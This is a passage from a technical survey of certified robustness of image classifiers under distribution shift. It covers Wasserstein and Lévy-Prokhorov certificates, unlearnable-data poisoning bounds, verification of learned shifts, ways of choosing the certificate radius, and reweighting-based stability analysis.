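Kumar and colleagues also applied the theorem to *unlearnable* datasets, an idea from Huang and colleagues (2021). The publisher of such a dataset slightly alters each picture before releasing it. A network trained on the altered pictures scores well on other altered pictures from the same release, but badly on clean ones. People could use this to stop others from training on their photographs. A dishonest seller could also use it to sell a useless classifier, because the classifier would do well on the validation pictures the seller supplies.

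The theorem limits this deception. If no alteration is larger than ε, the distributions of altered and clean pictures are within a W1 distance of ε, and the randomized model's accuracies on them differ by at most ψ(ε). Since the theorem holds for any network, it covers one trained on the poisoned data. The buyer can measure accuracy on held-out poisoned pictures and subtract ψ(ε) to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy on clean ones.

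For example, suppose the noise level σ is 0.4, as in the main experiment, and take invented values of 0.1 for ε and 80% for accuracy on the poisoned validation set. Accuracy on clean pictures is then at least 70%. Each alteration has a fixed limit here, so the sharper formula of Zargarbashi and colleagues also applies and raises the guarantee to 72.3%.

The original attack by Huang and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value. Kumar and colleagues had to limit the Euclidean size of each alteration instead, and make the alterations independent of one another. The original attack adjusts all the pictures together while it trains a stand-in network, so each alteration can depend on every other picture. The validation pictures are then no longer independent samples, so an ordinary confidence bound on their average accuracy isn't valid.

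The new version splits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures into three parts. The attacker trains the stand-in network on 20,000 pictures, then discards those pictures. With that network fixed, the attacker separately alters each of the remaining pictures, 20,000 for the victim to train on and 10,000 for validation. The 10,000 test pictures stay clean. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a camera that poisons its own photographs with a built-in network. In a stronger version, the attacker anticipates the victim's noise by averaging over eight noisy copies of each picture.

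The modified attack still worked against an ordinary network, which had high validation accuracy and low test accuracy. With randomized inputs, the two accuracies were similar even when the alterations were large, but Kumar and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell substantially.

The theorem only partly supports the claim of a fundamental limit on making data unlearnable. It keeps a classifier's accuracy on the original data close to its accuracy on the altered data, but both can be low. A dishonest seller fails in that case, because the poor validation score reveals that the classifier is inaccurate. Someone who only wants to make photographs useless for training might still succeed. The guarantee also needs a value for ε, and a buyer may have no way of knowing how much the seller altered the pictures.

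### Beyond small images

All these experiments use 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The natural shifts come from the same formulas that define the ground metric, so the experiments don't test how well those formulas describe a change of camera or season. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distance functions may not suit more complicated changes, and suggest weather patterns and facial expressions as subjects for future work.

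Few researchers seem to have applied Wasserstein accuracy certificates to larger models since then. Certificates for single inputs are much more advanced. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a provable accuracy of 59% on ImageNet for any change with a Euclidean size below 57/255, or about 0.22. This implies a W1 certificate around the test pictures, by the knapsack argument. At a radius of 0.05, an adversary can push at most 0.05/0.22, or about 22%, of the probability beyond the certified distance, which leaves an accuracy of at least 36%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which also certifies individual inputs rather than a distribution, replaces most of the sampling with calculations on a locally linear approximation of the network and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

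More recently, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) attempted a distribution-level certificate in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*. Their bound has the same form as the earlier Lipschitz certificate, with a constant that neural network verification software would supply. They assume covariate shift in the usual sense and measure W1 only between the input distributions.

The proof has a gap because it compares the expected loss at two inputs but uses the label probabilities of only one. For example, the earlier source has half its mass at input 0 with label 0 and half at input 1 with label 1. A model that always answers 0 has an error rate of 50% on this source and a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the bound on its error rate is 50% at every radius. But if all the mass moves to input 1, where the label is 1, the error rate is 100%. The bound is valid if mass keeps its label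 when it moves between inputs, as it does under the label-preserving metric, but it is then the same as the earlier certificate.

Published W1 certificates with measured accuracies for language models or control systems are hard to find, if any exist. Some may have been published under other names.

### Shifts learned from examples

Fog and snow have no simple formula, so in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) train a generative network to produce them. The network takes a picture and a short list of numbers, called a *latent code*, and returns the picture with, say, more or less fog. For each test picture, they try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer on every version the network can produce from codes up to a size δ.

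They join the generator and the classifier into one network and give it to a verifier, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. The difficulty is the generator's last layer, which uses S-shaped sigmoid functions, one for each output value. Verifiers handle straight lines much better than curves. Wu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Enclose each sigmoid curve between straight lines, which allows slightly more outputs than the real network can produce.
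2. Ask the verifier for a proof. A proof for the looser network also holds for the real one.
3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, check it against the real curves. If it is genuine, the classifier has failed.
4. If it is not, add a bound made of two line segments that excludes it, and try again.

The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified test pictures they could certify for ordinary classifiers.

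| Dataset and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The scale of δ depends on the generator and the picture, so a lower count for rotation than for blur doesn't show that rotation is the more dangerous shift. On MNIST, training on pictures from a learned generator raised the certified share at δ = 0.1 to 86.6%, from 62.4% with ordinary training.

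These certificates apply the same limit to every picture, but the knapsack argument can again turn them into a guarantee for a limit on the average. For fog, suppose the average size of the latent code is at most 0.05. At worst, the adversary needs none of this allowance to fool the classifier on the 16 uncertified pictures, uses 0.02 on the 20 certified only to 0.1, and uses the remaining 0.03 on 15 more at 0.2 each. At least 49 of the 100 pictures are still classified correctly, whichever ones the adversary alters.

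Wu and colleagues' method can handle fog because it doesn't require two transformations in a row to be equivalent to a single one. The proof for randomized models doesn't carry over directly, since adding fog twice with a learned generator may not match the result of any single latent code. But Wu and colleagues have to verify each picture separately, which takes an average of 256 seconds per picture for fog at δ = 0.5, while Kumar and colleagues certify a whole distribution in 25 seconds. Their method also works only with classifiers that a verifier can handle. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes this work, these are smaller than popular networks such as ResNet.

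The guarantee covers only pictures the generator can produce. Earlier theory shows that, under favourable conditions, some latent code gives a picture close to each real shifted one, but the classifier could still fail on the real picture because the two are not identical. A failed proof comes with a counterexample that people can inspect to find the cause. The classifier is at fault if the picture shows believable fog, but the generator needs more training if the picture looks like nothing a camera would record.

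## How to set the radius for a real shift

A certificate holds for every target distribution within a radius r, so r must be large enough to cover the real change between the source and the target. If the ball is centred on a finite sample, r must also cover the gap between that sample and the source distribution. Collecting more source data shrinks this gap but not the change from source to target. Birrell and Shen similarly divide earlier work into methods whose radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows, which are meant to prevent overfitting, and methods with a fixed radius, which are meant to protect against attacks.

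By the triangle inequality, the radius can be set by adding the distance from the sample to the source and the distance from the source to the target. If these are at most 0.1 and 0.3, a ball of radius 0.4 around the sample contains the target. This method fails for images because the distance from the sample to the source is far too large.

### How far a sample is from its source

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the average distance between a sample of n points and its source. As *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates their theorem, the average W1 distance for data in d dimensions is at most a constant times

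- n^(−1/2) if d = 1
- n^(−1/2) × log(1 + n) if d = 2
- n^(−1/d) if d is 3 or more

plus a term that matters only if extreme values are common. Pixel values have a fixed range, so for images that term is negligible. The theorem proves that the constant exists but gives no value for it.

The rate cannot be improved for data that have a density, because there is a lower bound of the same order, n^(−1/d), which Weed and Bach (2017) credit to Dudley in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*. Halving the distance therefore takes about 2^d times as much data.

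A short calculation gives actual numbers. Suppose an input consists of d independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest change to any value. The inputs within a distance t of a given sample point fill a cube of volume at most (2t)^d, so n sample points have at most a share n(2t)^d of all inputs within that distance. Averaging the distance to the nearest sample point gives

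W1(sample, source) ≥ ½ × n^(−1/d) × d/(d + 1)

| Dimension d | Least possible W1, n = 10,000 | Least possible W1, n = 1,000,000 | Extra data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 1,024 times |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 34 million times |
| 3,072 | 0.498 | 0.498 | about 10^925 times |

The last row has as many values as a small colour image. A single grey image, with every value at 0.5, is a distance of 0.4998 from this source, so 10,000 examples can hardly get any closer. The attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier used a radius of 8/255, or 0.031.

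Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on the data's *intrinsic dimension*, which for photographs may be much lower than the number of pixels, since photographs are not random noise. But even if they behaved like the data in the 25-dimensional row, a sample would need more than 10^29 photographs to get within 0.031 of the source.

Clustered data converge faster at first. If the data lie in m balls of radius Δ, in a space of diameter 1, Weed and Bach bound the average W1 distance by 12√(m/n) for n up to m/(2Δ)². With ten clusters of radius 0.01, the bound holds for samples of up to 25,000 points, and at that size it is still 0.24, nearly a quarter of the space's diameter. They also prove that the distance varies very little from one sample to the next, so a lucky sample is unlikely to make it much smaller.

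### Guarantees that don't need the source inside the ball

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a tutorial, points out that a guarantee can hold even when the ball does not contain the source. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, W1 is the largest difference between the sample and source averages of any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. One such function is the distance to the nearest sample point, which is zero on the sample and, in high dimensions, large almost everywhere else. This explains the large values in the table above. A model's loss is unlikely to resemble this function. For a single bounded loss chosen in advance, the sample average is typically within about 1/√n of the true average in any dimension.

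Training is harder, because the algorithm chooses the model by looking at the sample. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves a guarantee that covers a whole class of models at once. For Wp with p between 1 and 2, and a radius of order 1/√n, the following holds with high probability for every model in the class:

true average loss ≤ worst-case loss around the sample + a remainder of order 1/n

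Both orders omit logarithmic factors. The guarantee works because the worst-case loss in a small ball exceeds the sample average by roughly the radius times the *variation* of the loss. For W1 the variation is the Lipschitz constant, and for W2 it is the root-mean-square size of the gradient. A loss that varies little also has a small sampling error, so a margin proportional to the variation covers that error.

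Gao's analysis places conditions on the data and the loss. To relate the worst case to the variation, the analysis requires the loss to have a finite Lipschitz constant for W1 and a gradient that changes at a bounded rate for W2. The zero-one loss meets neither condition, and the loss of a ReLU network generally fails the second. According to Gao, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had already proved the 1/√n rate for linear models, and Blanchet and colleagues had proved it more generally, but only in the limit of infinite data. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) later removed the remainder for broad classes of models, and Le and Malick (2024) extended the result to general transport costs and to networks with nonsmooth activations such as ReLUs.

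A radius of order 1/√n covers sampling error but not a real shift as well. For a fixed radius, Birrell and Shen compare the worst-case loss around the sample with the worst-case loss around the source. Their results cover label-preserving costs, including a fixed limit on how far each input can move. For losses between 0 and β, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nt²/β²), the lowest worst-case loss that training can reach on the sample is less than 2D + t below the corresponding value for the source. D measures how rich the class of models is, and it shrinks as n grows under suitable conditions. A small addition to the loss then accounts for sampling error, so the radius only has to cover the shift.

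Many researchers choose the radius by *cross-validation*, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026) do so in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, after deriving a theoretical radius. They train optimization algorithms, and the dimension of the space in which they measure distance grows with the number of steps the algorithm takes. The dimension is 89 for ten steps, so halving the theoretical radius would take about 2^89 times as much data. Cross-validation is a reasonable way to find a radius that trains a good model, but it does not measure how far any future distribution will be from the source, so a certificate still needs another argument for its radius.

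### A finished model needs only its accuracy

Sampling error is easy to handle if the model is already trained and the test set is new to it. The certificate for randomized models needs only a lower bound on source accuracy, which the Clopper-Pearson method gives for any number of pixels.

A similar argument works for the exact worst case, which depends on the distances to misclassification. Each test example has only one such distance, and the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the distribution of a single number can differ from its distribution in a sample. With 10,000 independent test examples, it gives 95% confidence that the share of source examples within a distance t of an error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the share in the test set, for every t at once. At worst, an extra 1.2% of the source is already misclassified, so the worst-case accuracy around the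 source is at most 1.2 points lower than around the test set, at every radius. The same holds with proven lower bounds in place of the true distances.

### Measuring the shift from two samples

Suppose an engineer estimates r as the W1 distance between 10,000 photographs from the source and 10,000 from the target. This estimate is too high on average, because the distance between samples is a maximum over many functions (by Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality), and the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. For example, two samples from the same source are some distance apart even though the true distance is zero.

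In high dimensions, this bias can hide the shift almost completely. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the mean of every value is 0.1 higher in the target than in the source. The true W1 in Euclidean distance is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5. But two random source images are about 19.6 apart, and a random source image and a random target image are about 20.4 apart. With 10,000 images in each sample, even the best matching pairs images that are only slightly closer than that. The estimate therefore rises by less than 1 when the true distance rises from 0 to 5.5. The effect is weaker for photographs, because their pixels are strongly correlated, but it is in the same direction.

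The uncorrected estimate is too large to be useful, but subtracting the distance between two halves of the source sample from it is dangerous. In this example, that would give a radius of about 0.8 for a shift of 5.5, and a certificate with that radius would not cover the target.

The upward bias allows a valid upper bound. In a space of diameter D, replacing one of 10,000 images changes the estimate by at most D/10,000. McDiarmid's inequality then gives 95% confidence that the true W1 is at most the estimate plus 1.7% of D. The bound works well when the data have few dimensions. If exposure varies over 5 stops and the two samples of exposures are 0.2 stops apart, the true distance is at most about 0.29 stops, with the same confidence.

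### What the faster approximations estimate

Exact solvers are slow for large samples, so practitioners often use one of two approximations. *Entropic* transport adds a penalty that favours spreading each source point's mass over many target points. Sinkhorn's algorithm then finds the best plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. The plan is a valid coupling, so its transport cost is never below W1. In the first worked example, where W1 was 1.5, the best plan has a transport cost of 1.74 if the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the coupling that pairs points independently, with a weight of 1. A smaller weight brings the transport cost closer to W1 but slows the algorithm and weakens the statistical advantage of entropic transport.

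The entropic cost is above zero even when the two distributions are identical. The *Sinkhorn divergence* corrects this by subtracting half the entropic cost between each distribution and itself. The result is no longer an upper bound on W1, so it can't simply serve as a certificate's radius.

*Sliced* transport projects both samples onto many random lines, calculates the distance along each line by sorting, and averages the results. Each projection is one-dimensional, so the estimate converges quickly whatever the dimension of the data. But projection never increases the distance between points, so the sliced distance is a lower bound on W1, and it is often far below W1. For the shift of 0.1 in each of 3,072 values, the sliced distance is about 0.08, while W1 is 5.5. A correction factor could recover 5.5 for this shift, but no single factor works for all shifts.

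### The missing labels

Calculating a label-preserving distance requires labels for both samples, and target data usually have none. Ignoring the labels can make the distance too small but never too large, because every label-preserving coupling is also a coupling of the inputs alone. If two classes trade places, for example, the distance between the inputs is zero, although the label-preserving distance is 1. The estimate of 0.29 stops can be too small for the same reason. If cups became a stop brighter and ties a stop darker, the overall distribution of exposures might not change.

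Using the model's predictions as labels is also unreliable, because they are most likely to be wrong when the data have shifted far. If the model mistakes dark cups for ties, the class frequencies no longer match and the distance becomes infinite. In the swap, the predicted labels make the distance zero.

If the engineer does have target labels, measuring accuracy directly is easier. With 1,000 labelled target photographs, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at most 3.9 points below the measured one. For that target, this bound is probably more useful than any certificate. Measured distances are still informative about future targets. Suppose someone has measured the distance from the source for 19 past deployments, and the next deployment is no more likely than any of the others to have the largest distance. Then the chance that its distance exceeds all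 19 is at most 5%. The assumption fails if conditions are steadily getting worse, for example because a lens is gathering dust.

### Shifts whose size is known in advance

The radius is easiest to justify when something other than data limits the shift. Suppose a sensor's specification guarantees that no reading is off by more than 0.02. Then W-infinity is at most 0.02, and so is every Wp. A specification of the typical error bounds the average move. If noise adds a root-mean-square error of one level (1/255) to each of 3,072 values, W2 is at most √3,072/255 = 0.22 in Euclidean distance, and so is W1. The certificate is weak in this case even though the radius is certain. For a model with Gaussian input noise of σ = 0.5, it subtracts 17 percentage points for a change that most people would not notice.

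The engineer can also set a radius without any target data when the transformation is known. If a website will compress every picture in a known way, the engineer can compress the source pictures and average the size of the change to estimate an upper bound on W1. But the engineer could also test the model on those compressed pictures, so a certificate is more useful when the transformation is only partly known. For example, a service contract may limit how far a camera's exposure can drift without specifying the direction or the pictures affected.

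For an attacker, r is a limit that the defender assumes. Kumar and colleagues knew the limit exactly because they imposed it themselves in their experiments. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can exceed it unless a physical or technical barrier enforces it, such as a filter that rejects pictures too different from a trusted copy. The certificate therefore shows how much damage an attacker could do only if the attacker stays within the assumed limit.

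### Predicting accuracy from a transport cost

Even when r is unknown, a transport cost may help predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled target data. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) computes this cost between the model's output probabilities on the target data and the source labels, rather than between source and target inputs.

A simple earlier method, *average confidence*, subtracts the model's highest class probability from 1 for each target input and averages the results. This estimate of the error rate is too low when the model is confidently wrong. Lu and colleagues' method, *Confidence Optimal Transport* (COT), assigns a label to every target input so that the labels occur as often as they do in the source. Assigning label y costs 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y, and the lowest average cost is the estimated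 error rate. (They write this as W-infinity, but it is an average cost and so a W1 distance, with the largest difference between any two class probabilities as the ground metric.)

For example, suppose half the photographs show cups and half show ties, but at dusk the model labels every photograph "cup" with a confidence of 0.9. Average confidence estimates an error rate of 10%. COT has to assign the label "tie" to half the photographs, each at a distance of 0.9 from the model's prediction, so its estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50%, which is correct.

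Lu and colleagues also tried COTT, a version with a threshold. They choose the threshold on labelled source data so that the share of inputs with a transport cost above it equals the model's error rate on that data. The estimated target error rate is then the share of target inputs with a cost above the same threshold. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points. ATC is a rival method that applies a threshold to the model's uncertainty and doesn't use transport.

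| Data and shift | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, artificial corruptions | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, unfamiliar kinds of object | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17, slides from other hospitals | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

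COT beat average confidence on every benchmark. Lu and colleagues also report that COT's estimates correlated more strongly with the true error than those of five other methods, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three network architectures. COTT was usually the most accurate, but it was off by 10.5 points on average when Nonliving-26 contained kinds of objects that were missing from the training data. On CivilComments, where class frequencies differ between source and target, COTT overestimated the error and did worse than average confidence.

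Lu and colleagues prove that, if the class frequencies are unchanged, COT's estimate of the error rate is at least half the total variation distance between the frequencies of the predicted labels and those of the true ones. In the dusk example, that distance is 0.5, so the estimate could not have been below 25%. But this lower bound is zero when the predicted labels have the right frequencies. If, after the shift, a model mistakes each of two equally common classes for the other with full confidence, COT estimates an error rate of zero even though the model is always wrong.

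A small average gap on past benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about the worst case on a new target. COT also can't be used to set the radius, because it measures distance between the model's outputs and labels, whereas a certificate requires a distance between the labelled source and target data.

A certificate can be used in reverse to test a proposed radius. The randomized model in the earlier worked certificate was right on 80% of the source and was guaranteed to be right on at least 60.3% of any target within 0.25 stops. If its accuracy on a large labelled sample from the target is 60%, then, sampling error aside, the shift must be larger than 0.25 stops, and a certificate that assumed a radius of 0.25 stops or less does not apply to this target. If accuracy had stayed at 80%, the engineer would have learned nothing about the size of the shift, since a large shift can leave accuracy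 unchanged.

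## Shifts that move some data and reweight or corrupt the rest

A certificate based on Wasserstein distance can be useless even when the distance is known exactly. Suppose 1% of the inputs move 1,000 units, all in the same direction, and the rest stay put. Then W1 = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point, because the model gives the same answers as before on 99% of the data. But a ball of radius 10 also contains the distribution in which every input moves 10 units, and in the example of ten photographs, a radius of 0.6 was enough to reduce worst-case accuracy to zero. Raising p makes the problem worse because the distance grows to √(0.01 × 1,000²) = 100 for W2 and 1,000 for W-infinity.

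Total variation works well for this shift, giving a distance of 0.01. But the distance can rise to 1 if the other 99% of the data also moves very slightly.

Wasserstein distance can be large when only the mix of subgroups changes. The winter mix of well-lit and dark photographs was 0.9 stops from the source, although no picture had changed. Under the label-preserving metric, even a small change in class frequencies gives an infinite distance. Researchers have built several larger sets of distributions to handle such shifts.

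### Small moves for most points, any move for a few

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues use a set with two parameters, a distance ε and a share ρ, in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025). They define

LP(P, Q) = min over couplings of the probability that d(z, z′) > ε

and the *Lévy-Prokhorov ball* contains every Q for which this is at most ρ. A move of up to ε is free, and every longer move counts the same, however long it is. They prove that one can reach any distribution in the ball in two steps. First, every point moves by at most ε, and then a share ρ of the mass goes anywhere. With ρ = 0, the set is a W-infinity ball, and with ε = 0 it is a total variation ball.

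The worst-case accuracy follows directly. A correct answer is safe if the example's distance to misclassification r is more than ε and the example is not in the share that can go anywhere. So

worst-case accuracy = (share of examples with r > ε) − ρ

or zero if that is negative. For the 1% example, ε = 0 and ρ = 0.01, so a model with 90% accuracy keeps at least 89%. If the other 99% can also move by up to 0.15 stops, the ten photographs give 80 − 1 = 79%, because eight of the ten are more than 0.15 stops from an error.

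Other certificates can use the same allowance, since changing a share ρ of the mass lowers accuracy by at most ρ. The randomized model certified earlier kept at least 60.3% accuracy within a W1 radius of 0.25 stops. If a further 1% of the mass may move anywhere, it keeps at least 59.3%. Including that 1% in the average movement would raise the radius above 10 stops and leave no guarantee.

Under the label-preserving metric, a label change is an infinite distance, but a ball that lets a fraction ρ of the data move any distance can include some label changes. A change in class frequencies from 50/50 to 60/40 moves 10% of the data to another class, so it fits in a ball with ρ = 0.1. When one shift follows another, the distance limits add up, and so do the fractions allowed to exceed them. If 99% of a camera's pictures drift by at most 0.2 stops by September and 99% by at most another 0.3 by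 December, then at least 98% have drifted by at most 0.5.

### A test on sets of labels

Aolaritei and colleagues developed their results for *conformal prediction*, in which a model returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method gives each label a score, which is high if the label looks implausible. It computes the score of the correct label for each calibration example and takes roughly the 90th percentile of these scores as a threshold. For a new input, it returns every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

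If the distribution of scores shifts within a Lévy-Prokhorov ball, the threshold has to rise. The share ρ raises the percentile, and ε, now measured in units of score, is added to the score at that percentile. With 1,000 calibration examples and ρ = 0.01, the new threshold is the 91st percentile plus ε. The theorem guarantees that the set contains the correct label with probability at least 910/1,001 − 0.01, or 89.9%. If ρ reaches 10%, the only safe set is the one that contains every label. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same threshold for safe planning.

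A shift of ε in the images becomes a shift of at most kε in the scores, where k is the score's Lipschitz constant. Aolaritei and colleagues tested this on MNIST and ImageNet by adding noise to every test image and replacing up to 5% of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction fell further below 90% coverage as the changes grew, while their method stayed valid throughout. They used k = 2 because an estimated Lipschitz constant gave a rather loose bound. The theorem does not guarantee these results, since k = 2 has not been proven to be a Lipschitz constant of the score.

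They also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which new camera locations change the light, the background and how often each animal appears. The best combinations of ε and ρ reached 90% coverage with about 7 labels out of a possible 182. Finding these combinations required labelled photographs from the new locations, which an engineer usually doesn't have before deployment.

### Outliers in the reference data

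The data at the centre of the ball can contain outliers too, for example if a faulty sensor produced some of the training set. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, allow for this with a distance that ignores part of the mass:

robust Wp(P, Q) = min of Wp(P′, Q), over all P′ within a total variation distance ρ of P

(Their paper uses ε for the share and ρ for the radius.) In the 1% example, the robust distance is zero at ρ = 0.01. For p = 1, the radius limits how far the remaining mass moves on average, whereas a Lévy-Prokhorov ball limits each movement separately.

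The purpose here is training, often with losses that have no upper limit. Under the zero-one loss, a share ρ of bad data can change the average by at most ρ. Under an unbounded loss, even a tiny share can change it by any amount if the points are far enough away. Nietert and colleagues therefore keep only those distributions in the ball whose spread is limited, for instance those with a variance of at most 1 in every direction. For W1 they prove that the trained model's average loss on clean data exceeds that of the best model by at most a constant times

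L × ( ε + √(dρ) )

where ε is the radius, d is the number of dimensions and L is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in general. With 1% of outliers, √(dρ) is 1 in 100 dimensions and about 5.5 in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image. If the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the inputs, k replaces d. Ordinary Wasserstein training has no such protection, and in some simple regression problems the same contamination can make its excess loss grow without limit.

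For computation they use a one-sided version that discards a share ρ of the observed data. Its dual formula resembles the one for the ordinary ball, but it has an extra term for the limit on spread and averages only the largest fraction 1 − ρ of the penalised maxima. The adversary therefore discards the points that harm the model least.

### Combining transport with reweighting

Allowing a share of the mass to go anywhere is wasteful when the target contains only familiar examples in new proportions. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, give every data point a weight w, initially 1, and let an adversary change both the point and its weight. The weights must still average 1. For a point that moves from z to z′, the cost is

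θ₁ × w × d(z, z′) + θ₂ × φ(w)

where d is the squared distance between inputs, and infinite if the label changes. One choice of φ is w log w − w + 1, which makes the average cost of reweighting the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If θ₁ is infinite, only weights can change, and if θ₂ is infinite, only inputs can. Although no example can change its label, class frequencies can change through the weights. Going from 50/50 to 60/40 takes weights of 1.2 and 0.8 and costs only 0.02 × θ₂.

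Instead of fixing a radius, Blanchet and colleagues ask for the lowest cost at which the model's loss reaches a chosen level. For the zero-one loss, the calculation again needs only the distances to misclassification. Take the ten photographs, with an error rate of 10%, and let θ₁ = 17 and θ₂ = 1. The lowest costs of raising the error rate to 50% are:

| Permitted changes | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
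| Weights only | 0.51 |
| Inputs only | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.21 |

With both kinds of change, the adversary moves only the two correctly classified photographs closest to an error, then raises the combined weight of these two and the one that was misclassified from the start to half of the total. Someone who tested the model against each kind of change separately would overestimate its stability. The calculation also serves as a certificate that accuracy stays above 50% under every shift smaller than 0.21.

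For neural networks, Blanchet and colleagues search for the worst changes by gradient ascent, which can overestimate the size of the smallest harmful shift and so doesn't certify anything. They compared three ways of training a small network on US census data and on records of COVID-19 patients in Brazil. Adversarial training made the network more stable when changes to inputs were lightly penalised, and a method that emphasises examples with a high loss did so when changes to the examples' weights were lightly penalised. Protection against one kind of shift did not reliably carry over to the other.

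Birrell and Shen study a closely related distance, the *transport-regularised divergence*. It reweights the source P into an intermediate distribution η, transports η to Q, and adds the costs of the two steps:

D(Q, P) = min over η of { f-divergence of η from P + transport cost from η to Q }

With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this is the cost above with θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ absorbed into the transport cost. The worst-case loss at radius r is then

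min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log E_P[ exp(m/λ) ] }

where m is the same penalised maximum as in the dual for transport alone. The only new step is the exponential average, which gives more weight to the points where the attack does most damage.

Their guarantee that the worst-case loss around the sample is close to the worst-case loss around the source also holds for this distance, but the probability of failure now includes a term exp(−2n(p − p₀)²) for each class, where n is the number of examples, p is the class's share of the data and p₀ is a constant smaller than p. For a class with p = 0.05 and p₀ = 0.04, this term is 13.5% with 10,000 examples and less than 0.005% with 50,000, so large samples are needed when some classes are rare.

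Neither of these combined costs helps with the 1% example. Reweighting only changes the weights of existing points, so the mass that ends up 1,000 units away still has to travel there.

If the groups are known, the certificate can be tighter than with any of these sets. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss when the proportions of groups change by a limited Hellinger distance while the contents of each group stay the same. It also requires each label to be equally common in every protected group, such as each sex. Without that condition, the idea applies to the earlier winter example, where the general Hellinger certificate guaranteed 64% accuracy. If only the mix of groups can change, the worst case at the same distance is the winter mix itself, with 85.2% accuracy, and no mix can bring accuracy below 82%,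 the accuracy on dark photographs alone. If the pictures within each group also shift, an engineer can certify each group with its own Wasserstein ball and then take the worst mix.

### Which shifts occur in practice

*Label-preserving* certificates are best suited to shifts in which the inputs change but keep their labels. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the distribution of inputs dominate in vision and language. Tabular data about people are different. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. The most common kind was a change in the probability of the label given the input, which was the main cause of the performance loss in 80% of the 169 source-target pairs they analysed.

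For example, suppose a model uses people's occupations to predict whether they have a high income. There are two equally common occupations, A and B, a distance of 1 apart. In the source region, 70% of people in A and 30% of people in B have a high income. In the target region, the figures are 60% and 40%. A model that predicts "high" for A and "low" for B is right 70% of the time in the source region and 60% in the target region.

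Under the label-preserving metric, the target is at a W1 distance of 0.1. The metric treats the shift as 5% of the mass moving from A to B with high incomes and 5% moving from B to A with low incomes, even though nobody has changed occupation. If the engineer had placed the occupations 10 units apart, the distance would be 1 for the same loss of accuracy. If incomes had fallen in A but not risen in B, the frequency of high incomes would have changed and the distance would be infinite. A Lévy-Prokhorov ball with ε = 0 and ρ = 0.1 covers the original shift and guarantees 60% accuracy, which is exactly right, but choosing that ρ requires already knowing that a tenth of the mass has changed.

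So a label-preserving certificate guarantees little about accuracy under the most common shifts in these tabular datasets. A better ground metric for the inputs wouldn't fix this, because the correct answers have changed. The evidence is limited because much of it comes from US census data, and five datasets can't represent every use of tabular data. It also doesn't apply directly to photographs, where poor light doesn't change what an object is. But photographs rarely shift in only one way. In iWildCam, the frequencies of the animals change along with the light, and the change in frequencies alone makes the label-preserving distance infinite.

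### The price of a larger set

The table shows the radius or share each set needs to contain each of three simple shifts. All use the label-preserving metric, with plain distance as the transport cost.

| Set | 1% of inputs move 1,000 units | Every input moves 0.1 units | Class frequencies go from 50/50 to 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 ball | 10 | 0.1 | infinite |
| Total variation ball | 0.01 | up to 1 | 0.1 |
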